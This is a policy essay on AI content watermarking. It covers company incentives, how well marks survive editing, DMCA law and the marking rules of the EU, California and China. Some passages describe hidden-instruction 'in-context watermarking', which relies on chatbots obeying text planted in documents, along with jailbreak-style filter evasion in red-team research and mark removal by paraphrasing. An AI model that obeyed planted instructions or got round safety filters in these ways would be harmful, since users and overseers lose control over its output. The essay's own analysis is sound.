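A mandate adds a penalty for not marking. According to Conventus Law, the maximum fine for breaking the EU's marking rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For A this is €30 million, far less than the €110 million it could save by not marking anywhere. But suppose A makes a quarter of its sales in the EU and can mark only the text it supplies there. Marking would then cost it at most €27.5 million, so the maximum fine, imposed every year, would just be enough to deter it. If the regulator noticed the breach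 only half the time, the expected fine would fall to €15 million, and breaking the law would be cheaper for A.

Real regulators can also order a company to change its product, and business customers may avoid a supplier that ignores the law. Even so, the example suggests that companies will tend to mark only where they have to, and that a mandate works only if someone can tell when a mark is missing or too weak.

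### OpenAI's withheld watermark

The Wall Street Journal's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Seetharaman and Barnum, August 2024) reports that OpenAI had built a text watermark but not released it. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* adds that the watermark and its detector had been ready for about a year and that the company was divided over releasing them.

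The Journal described two surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI introduced watermarks and a rival didn't. If those users cut their use by a third on average, OpenAI would lose about a tenth of its traffic, as company A does in the table when it marks alone. The survey doesn't show how much they would actually have cut back, and people often keep using a product they have threatened to leave.

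An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by BTW Media publicly gave other reasons, saying that bad actors could circumvent the watermark and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers. Both concerns are reasonable. Even with a perfect detector, people who use a chatbot to help them write in a second language would have more marked text than fluent writers who don't use one. But these concerns and the commercial one all favoured withholding the watermark, so outsiders can't tell which mattered most.

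OpenAI changed course on 5 October 2026, announcing a text watermark called textGrain for eligible users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the EU. According to Rijo, customers anywhere who build on OpenAI's models can also turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. On 6 November, Timewell (2026) still could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users. The EU's transition period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December.

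OpenAI held its watermark back while marking was voluntary, then announced default watermarking only where the law required it. This is what the example predicts, although OpenAI also says that starting in one region lets it learn. Few customers will probably choose the opt-in version if their readers would think less of marked text.

Anthropic marks text from its new models worldwide because it doesn't "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". If customers outside the EU dislike watermarks as much as the survey suggests, some should move from Claude to ChatGPT. Usage figures would be better evidence of their dislike than what people said in 2023, though an analyst would have to separate the effect of the watermark from the effects of new models and prices.

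Google's decision to mark Gemini's text before any law required it fits the example less well. One explanation is that customers have little reason to leave over a mark that nobody else can check. A student may worry about a teacher's detector, but the teacher can't check an essay for Google's mark because Google's public checker doesn't accept text. A provider can therefore mark everything and still keep its customers by restricting detection, but the public then gets much less from the marks.

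### Why image marks spread faster

Google's SynthID is now on more than 180 billion images and videos, and several other companies use it. Nothing comparable happened with text before the EU rule took effect.

Customers probably have less to lose from marks on images than from marks on text, because people often send a chatbot's text under their own names to a teacher, an employer or a client. Someone who generates a picture for a birthday card or a slide rarely needs others to believe they made it. Professional illustrators are an important exception.

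Image marks also survive ordinary use much better. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested marks on five outputs each of text, audio, images and video. They paraphrased and summarised the text, compressed the images, changed the speed of the audio and video, and added noise to everything except the text.

| Medium | Unedited outputs detected | Changed outputs detected |
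|---|---|---|
| Text and audio | 9 of 10 | 1 of 20 |
| Images and video | 10 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The samples were tiny, and some failures came from a strict threshold, since most of the noisy audio passed once the researchers recalibrated the detector. But a larger test with 500 marked outputs per system gave a similar result. Detection stayed above 90% for image and video marks at a false positive rate of about 1%, and fell well below 90% for text and audio marks. Customers and regulators can therefore expect more reliable detection from a company that pays to mark images than from one that pays to mark text.

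Companies can also share an image marking system more easily than a text one, because SynthID-Image works on finished pictures from any generator. Each new partner makes the shared checker more useful to the public. A text mark usually has to be built into the software that chooses each word, and every provider has its own key. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) concluded that no text method could work across providers unless the providers and regulators agreed on it together.

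The spread of SynthID is not clear proof that companies will mark images voluntarily. Google started using it years before the EU deadline, but OpenAI added it to its images in May 2026, less than three months before the rule took effect.

### How many generators carry marks

*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them and adequate visible labels for deepfakes in 18%.

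These figures count generators, so they can't be compared directly with Google's 180 billion items. A few large companies may produce most of the world's synthetic images, so the share of images with a mark could be well above 38%. That would help anyone labelling ordinary content, but someone planning a deception could still choose any of the 31 generators without adequate marking.

Indicator's later tests measured whether platforms labelled AI content, which is a different question. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories to the EU's voluntary code on marking, but signing it is only a promise to comply. Repeating the 50-generator study now that the transition period has ended would show much more clearly what the mandate has changed.

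### Copyright gives users a reason to remove marks

Even customers who don't want to deceive voters or cheat in an exam may want a mark removed, because some platforms now treat AI content less favourably. For example, Axios reports that Snap stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed. A video maker who depends on that feed could lose viewers because of a mark.

Copyright creates another motive. In the United States and many other countries, copyright protects only what a human created. In the second part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. A person can still own the parts they contributed, such as their own drawing or a creative arrangement of generated images. Anyone registering a work with the Office has to disclose AI-generated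 material that is more than trivial.

Suppose a publisher pays €1,500 for exclusive rights to a cover illustration, but would pay only €100 for a picture that competitors could legally copy. A designer who generated the whole cover from a prompt can gain €1,400 by removing the mark and claiming to have drawn it. Removing the mark hides evidence that the designer may not have a copyright, but doesn't create one.

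An illustrator with a valid claim to a picture may also be tempted to remove its mark. If someone draws a cover by hand and uses AI to clean up the background, the file may carry the same mark as a fully generated picture. The mark doesn't determine who owns the picture, but a cautious client may still ask questions or offer less money.

Copyright marks were meant to support an owner's claim, so pirates had a motive to remove them. An AI mark can weaken the claim of the person holding the file, which gives that person the same motive. A signed record of the original drawing and each later edit could work better for an illustrator. They would want to keep it because it would help show which parts a person made.

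### Enforceable standards or better incentives

Nemecek and colleagues argue that marking without standards risks becoming symbolic compliance. A company improves its reputation by announcing a watermark, whether or not outsiders can check that it works. The EU rule requires marks to be robust "as far as this is technically feasible" but sets no minimum detection rate. In the two-company example, A's cheapest response would be a mark that satisfies the regulator but fades quickly enough to keep customers happy.

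One proposal is to test every system against a shared set of ordinary edits. In sensitive settings such as elections and education, the detector would have to find at least 90% of marked outputs after those edits, with a false positive rate of at most 1%. For the most critical uses, the thresholds would be 95% and 0.1%. Accredited auditors would run the tests without seeing the secret key, and companies that failed or refused could face fines. Because companies can design for a known test, auditors would also need to check products in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, passed the standard laboratory test for years before independent researchers measured their emissions on the road.

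Another of their experiments shows why rules for one company aren't enough. They marked 250 passages from one model with SynthID-Text and had a second model paraphrase them. The first mark's detection rate was about 82% before paraphrasing, measured on a slightly different calibration, and 6.8% after. When the second model added its own mark, a detector found that mark in 43.2% of the passages. A model that adds no mark can therefore remove most of the benefit of another company's marking, so the value of each company's marking depends on whether its competitors also mark their text.

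Nemecek and colleagues are right that a law needs a measurable threshold, because otherwise nobody can distinguish a serious attempt from a token one. Their word "symbolic" seems too strong for image marks, which worked well in their own tests without a common standard. Their proposal is hardest to apply to text, because existing text marks would fail the 90% test. A regulator would have to lower the threshold, keep AI text out of sensitive settings or wait for better technology.

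One objection to labeling is that labels on some misleading content make people more likely to believe the rest. One proposed answer is to make companies publish the known weaknesses of their marks. This would help auditors, but few people looking at a news feed will read a technical document about a detector.

In *LLM Watermarking Should Align Stakeholders' Incentives for Practical Adoption* (2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of watermarking to conflicting interests among providers, platforms and users. They look for uses in which the party that wants a watermark can also arrange for it. Model watermarks already suit providers because they protect the providers' own property. Text watermarks offer providers little if their only purpose is to prevent misuse, but they could be worthwhile for cleaning training data or for users who choose to show where their text came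 from.

The main example is *in-context watermarking*. A conference organiser hides an instruction in a paper sent out for review, perhaps asking for an unusual pattern of words. If a reviewer breaks the rules by pasting the paper into a chatbot, the chatbot follows the instruction and the review contains the pattern. The organiser can detect cheating, ordinary users see no loss of quality, and the provider doesn't have to run a detector.

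This solves the incentive problem, but only where a trusted person supplies the document. It also relies on the chatbot following hidden instructions. Attackers use the same trick to hijack AI systems, so developers have good reason to train their models to ignore them. A safer model might therefore make this kind of watermark less reliable.

### Measuring a whole platform

Susser and colleagues recommend using weak marks to measure how much synthetic content circulates. This use gives customers less reason to leave a provider that marks its output, because an estimate for a million posts identifies nobody, whereas a label on a single text can hurt the person who posted it.

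Providers could strengthen this effect by running the detector only on large collections and reporting only the total number of texts flagged, so a teacher could not use it to accuse a student. They would have to round the totals or add a little random error, because otherwise someone could test a single essay by submitting the same thousand texts with and without it and comparing the totals.

Platforms might also pay to measure how much AI-generated content they receive. One of Susser and colleagues' examples is a music streaming service, where AI-generated songs can take listeners away from artists and, if the songs are bad, drive them off the service. Both the service and the artists would benefit from knowing how quickly such music is spreading. Another example is a scientific preprint site, whose managers could see whether AI-generated papers were increasing and adjust their screening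 without judging each author.

Susser and colleagues point out that scientists must calibrate wastewater tests against independent data, whereas a watermark comes largely calibrated because its designers control both marking and detection. This is true of content from providers that mark their output, but estimating the total amount of synthetic content requires outside information about what everyone else produces.

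Suppose 12% of the papers on a preprint site contain marked text, after correcting for detection errors, and 60% of the AI-written papers there come from models that mark their output. The true share of AI-written papers is then 12% / 0.6, or 20%. If a year later the marked share is still 12%, but authors have switched models so that only 40% of AI-written papers come from models that mark, the true share has risen to 30%. The site's managers would miss this increase if they tracked only the marked share. To detect it, they would need surveys or sales figures showing which models authors use.

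## Laws that protect marks and laws that require them

Laws that require AI marks are only a few years old, but US law has protected the locks and labels on copyrighted works since 1998, when Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 1201 covers bypassing a technical lock, and section 1202 covers removing or falsifying information about who owns a work.

### What a claimant has to prove

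According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), section 1201 bans most attempts to bypass technology that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. A claimant has to show that the work is copyrighted, that the measure controls access to it, and that the defendant bypassed the measure without permission. The wording doesn't require proof that the defendant then made illegal copies. The section also bans supplying tools designed mainly to bypass such measures, such as DeCSS.

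Rightsholders now use section 1201 against AI developers. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from February 2026* (2026) describes a suit that accuses the AI company Runway of bypassing YouTube's download protections to collect training videos.

A watermark usually doesn't control access to a work, however. Anyone can open a picture that carries SynthID, so erasing the mark gives no new access. A mark like Cinavia comes closer to an access control, because it helps determine whether a Blu-ray player will play the film.

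Section 1202 looks more promising, because it protects "copyright management information", such as a work's title, author, owner and terms of use. The claimant has to prove that the defendant removed the information intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that this would enable or conceal copyright infringement. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation.

The second requirement is hard to meet. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, two photographers sued a company whose software dropped the metadata from property photographs. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2018 because they had not shown that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the loss would lead to infringement. A social network that discards C2PA records when it compresses pictures could presumably use the same defense.

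AI marks fit section 1202 even less well. They identify a generator instead of an author or owner, and if nobody owns copyright in the output, removing the mark can't conceal an infringement of it. Someone who strips the mark from a fake recording before an election is deceiving voters, which the section doesn't punish. The section also excludes information that identifies the user of a work, so it may not protect a mark that identifies a user's account.

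### The threat to Felten's team

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and the colleagues who had defeated SDMI's watermarks planned to present their paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh on 26 April 2001. On 9 April, Matthew Oppenheim wrote to warn them against presenting it. Oppenheim was secretary of the SDMI Foundation and a senior lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America.

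The team had entered SDMI's challenge under an online agreement and had not accepted any prize money. In the letter, quoted in Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, Oppenheim argued that the agreement didn't allow entrants to disclose what they had learned, so publishing could expose the team to "actions under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act".

On the day of the talk, Felten read a statement for Craver and colleagues instead of presenting the paper. It said that the recording industry association, the SDMI Foundation and Verance had threatened to sue the researchers, the conference organisers and the employers of both. The team withdrew because litigation is "costly, time-consuming, and uncertain, regardless of the merits".

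In June the researchers, backed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked a federal court to confirm their right to publish. The industry replied that it had never intended to sue, and the team presented the paper at another conference in August. The judge dismissed the case in November, so no court decided whether publishing the research would have broken the law.

The threat did little to protect the watermarks, because websites soon carried both Oppenheim's letter and the full paper. But it delayed the formal presentation by almost four months without anyone having to prove a violation.

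### The 2024 decision on AI research

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants have to show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a class of works over the next three years.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* describes a petition from Jonathan Weiss to let people circumvent controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne (a security company), the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and academic researchers wanted a broader exemption for "trustworthiness" research, including research on discrimination, synthetic sexual imagery and other harmful output. An existing exemption for good-faith security research might not cover such work, because a model that discriminates is not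 necessarily insecure.

Their research often involves getting past safeguards, for example by adding text to a prompt so that a filter no longer recognises a forbidden request. One study in the record tested such methods on 13 kinds of request that OpenAI prohibited, including fraud and hate speech.

The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of the research. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which the Copyright Office has to consult, also stressed its value and supported enabling it. The opponents included the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that the exemption would extend to disc players and televisions, since manufacturers were adding AI to them.

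In October 2024 the Librarian refused the exemption. The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but gave two reasons for turning it down. First, the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own online services. Even without section 1201, a company could limit the number of requests, forbid certain tests in its terms of service, and close the account of anyone who ran them. Second, the supporters' draft covered only research that the system's owner or operator had authorised, although their complaint was about operators who refused permission.

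Second, the research probably didn't fall under section 1201 anyway. The evidence didn't show which copyrighted programs, if any, a person gains access to by getting a chatbot to answer a forbidden question. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgement on "the underlying policy around the proposed research" (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

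Supporters found some comfort in the second reason. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called it good news that common research techniques alone don't violate the section. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* was more cautious, noting that the ruling gave less protection than its backers had requested. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that researchers could now use these techniques "without fear of reprisal under DMCA". His claim goes too far, because the Register of Copyrights wrote that the conduct in the record did not "appear to implicate" section 1201, considered only online services, and can't bind a court.

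The same reasoning helps with many watermark tests. If a researcher generates a passage with Claude, rewords it on a laptop and submits it to a detector, none of those steps unlocks a copyrighted work. A contract, such as OpenAI's terms for its checking interface, is a more likely obstacle, and an exemption from copyright law doesn't change what a contract forbids. Oppenheim's 2001 letter was also based on a contract.

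These obstacles affect which systems outsiders study. Researchers told the U.S. Copyright Office that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's open models, because nobody can close the account of a person who runs a model locally. Similarly, Nemecek and colleagues tested Google's text watermark on one of the company's open models because outsiders can't get Gemini's detection scores.

Researchers who take hardware apart, say to find a camera's signing key, have more reason to worry about section 1201. The exemption for security research may protect them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it among the exemptions people asked to renew in 2026. In October the Register announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding,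 2027 Cycle* (2026). The renewals would run until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence.

### Marking rules in the EU, California and China

The newer laws are meant to help the public know what AI has made, so they require marks whether or not anyone owns the content.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | AI Act, Article 50 | AI Transparency Act | Labelling measures for synthetic content |
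| In force | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026, with more duties in 2027 and 2028 | 1 September 2025 |
| Who must mark | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Providers of generators with over a million monthly users, for images, audio and video only | Providers of generation services, for text as well as media |
| Who must offer a detector | Article 50 names nobody, but output must be detectable | The same providers, free of charge | Nobody has to offer one to the public, but platforms must check uploads for labels |
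| What removal the law forbids | None in Article 50 | From 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data | Malicious removal, alteration, forgery or concealment by anyone, and supplying tools for it |
| Does the mark identify the user? | Article 50 doesn't require it | Not directly, and the detector may not reveal personal data | Not directly, but providers must verify users' identities |

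Article 50 exempts tools from its marking requirement if they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. Separately, publishers must disclose deepfakes and AI text meant to inform people about matters of public interest. They needn't disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The AI provider's hidden mark is required even then, so a detector may flag an article that a newspaper can legally print without a label.

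The EU asks for marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. Nemecek and colleagues explain that the voluntary code of practice doesn't name a marking technique because no existing one has all four properties. Providers therefore test with their own methods until common benchmarks exist. Under the first draft of the code, from December 2025, signatories would offer a free detector, and their terms of use would prohibit removing the marks. Those terms bind a provider's customers, but not other people who find the file online.

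California's law requires a hidden disclosure containing the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. The provider must make its detector public, but may limit access to deal with demonstrable security risks. The disclosure doesn't contain the user's name, but a provider that keeps suitable logs could use the identifier to find the user's account.

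The law also tries to stop other companies from disabling the marks. A provider that licenses its generator must require the licensee to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. Revocation works for a model on the provider's own servers, but it doesn't delete a downloaded copy. From 2027, sites that host models for download may not knowingly offer generators that don't add the marks. This should reduce the supply of such generators on well-known sites, though not on file-sharing networks.

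From the same date, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and show users what they find. This duty directly addresses the failures found in the Washington Post and Indicator tests. During hearings on the amendment, industry argued that provenance data "may degrade or be lost for benign technical reasons", such as compression. The word "knowingly" protects platforms that lose data by accident, but it may also give them a reason not to look closely at what their compression software does. From 2028, camera makers must offer a provenance option on new devices.

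China's measures require both visible and hidden labels. The hidden label goes in the file's metadata and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A platform that finds such a label must tell viewers that the content is synthetic. If the label is missing but the platform detects other signs of AI generation, it must mark the content as suspected synthetic.

Users can ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must first remind them of their duty to label it and must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Because China also checks users' identities, the authorities can easily find out who asked for an unlabelled file. This helps them trace fraud, but it would also help them trace political satire. Nemecek and colleagues add that enforcement has been uneven even under China's stricter approach, and that mandates don't guarantee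 robust marks.

### A proposed US ban on tampering

No general federal law in the United States requires AI marks. A 2023 executive order directed agencies to develop standards for labelling synthetic content, but the Trump administration revoked it in 2025. Susser and colleagues expect a patchwork of public rules and private arrangements to continue.

The most direct proposal to protect provenance data is the COPIED Act, which senators introduced in 2024 and again in April 2025. The 2025 version went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapses in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The bill would forbid knowingly removing or altering provenance information as part of an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. Large platforms would face a broader ban, with a narrow exception for research into their own security. Outside researchers would have to argue that an honest experiment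 isn't deceptive.

The bill would also require companies to get the owner's consent before training AI on content that carries provenance information, and would let owners sue. A newspaper could use the same signed record to prove that a photograph is real and to stop an AI company from training on it. Combining protection for owners with measures against deception may win the bill more votes, but it gives AI companies a commercial reason to oppose it.

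### Do removal bans deter misuse?

A ban could be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop experts, because most people who want a mark gone will look for an app, and a law can make such apps harder to sell and advertise. Section 1201 had this effect on DVD copying. In 2004 US courts ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its popular copying software, and the company closed that year. Free tools remained available, but people had to find and trust them. A similar ban might keep one-click watermark removers out of the main app stores. Prosecutors could also add a charge when they catch a fraudster by other means.

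One argument against a ban on removing marks is that researchers are easier to sue than deceivers. A deceiver can remove a mark in private and post the file anonymously, whereas a researcher publishes the method under a real name and has an employer. Suppose removal carries a $25,000 penalty and the authorities identify one deceiver in a hundred, so that a deceiver's expected penalty is $250. If a researcher faces a 2% chance of a lawsuit that costs $500,000 to defend, the expected cost is $10,000, even if the researcher is certain to win.

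Measuring how well a mark resists removal also requires trying to remove it, which is the forbidden act, and a program that automates the test will usually work as a removal tool. If the law discourages published tests, the public has to rely on the companies' own figures, while attackers keep testing in private.

It is hard to measure how much research such laws have prevented. Many accounts of a chilling effect come from people who were asking for legal protection. The Felten case is well documented but unusual, and researchers have since published many attacks on AI watermarks under their own names. Existing law evidently doesn't stop work on open models and copied files. A new ban on removal tools could change that, because unlike section 1201 it would apply to watermarks that don't lock anything.

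A broad ban on removal and on removal tools would probably discourage more testing than misuse. The narrower bans look better. A rule against deceptive removal would still allow honest tests, and a rule against stripping by large platforms would apply to a few companies that regulators can find and inspect. The platform rule probably matters most for signed records, because platforms discard them from ordinary users' files without intending to deceive.

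### How a rule written for safety would differ

A safety rule would punish deception that harms people, whether or not anyone owns copyright in the file. It would also treat forging a mark as seriously as removing one. Section 1202 forbids false copyright information, but only when someone supplies it knowingly and with the intent to help or hide infringement. Copying an AI mark onto a genuine photograph of a massacre would not ordinarily infringe anyone's copyright, but it may do more harm than removing a mark from a fake.

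The right to sue would change too. Copyright owners sue to protect their own income and can ignore violations that cost them nothing. When someone strips the mark from a fraudulent video, the AI company may lose nothing, while the person in the video and the people it deceives are harmed. Those people, or a regulator acting for them, would need the right to sue.

Researchers would need a positive right instead of an exemption that somebody has to request every three years. The 2024 decision suggests that this right should protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, override terms of service that forbid testing, and stop providers from closing accounts because of unwelcome results. Some researchers who supported the exemption had already urged AI companies to promise these protections voluntarily. The law could still require researchers to keep private data confidential and to give the provider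 a short time to respond before they publish a working attack.

Official testing could exist alongside this right. Nemecek and colleagues point to the US programme for cryptographic products, in which accredited private laboratories run the tests and a government institute validates the results. Such laboratories would suit routine checks, but because they test against a fixed standard, they may miss problems that the designers did not anticipate, like those found by the SDMI team and the photographer who exposed Nikon's fault.

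Finally, people would need to be free to remove information that identifies them. Section 1201 of copyright law already lets people disable certain hidden collection of personal information. A witness who deletes the location and device number from a genuine video reduces a personal risk without misleading anyone about what happened. China's ban on "malicious" removal might spare that witness, but officials would decide what counts as malicious. A safer rule would explicitly allow people to remove personal details, and would require software to let them do so without destroying the label showing whether AI made the video.
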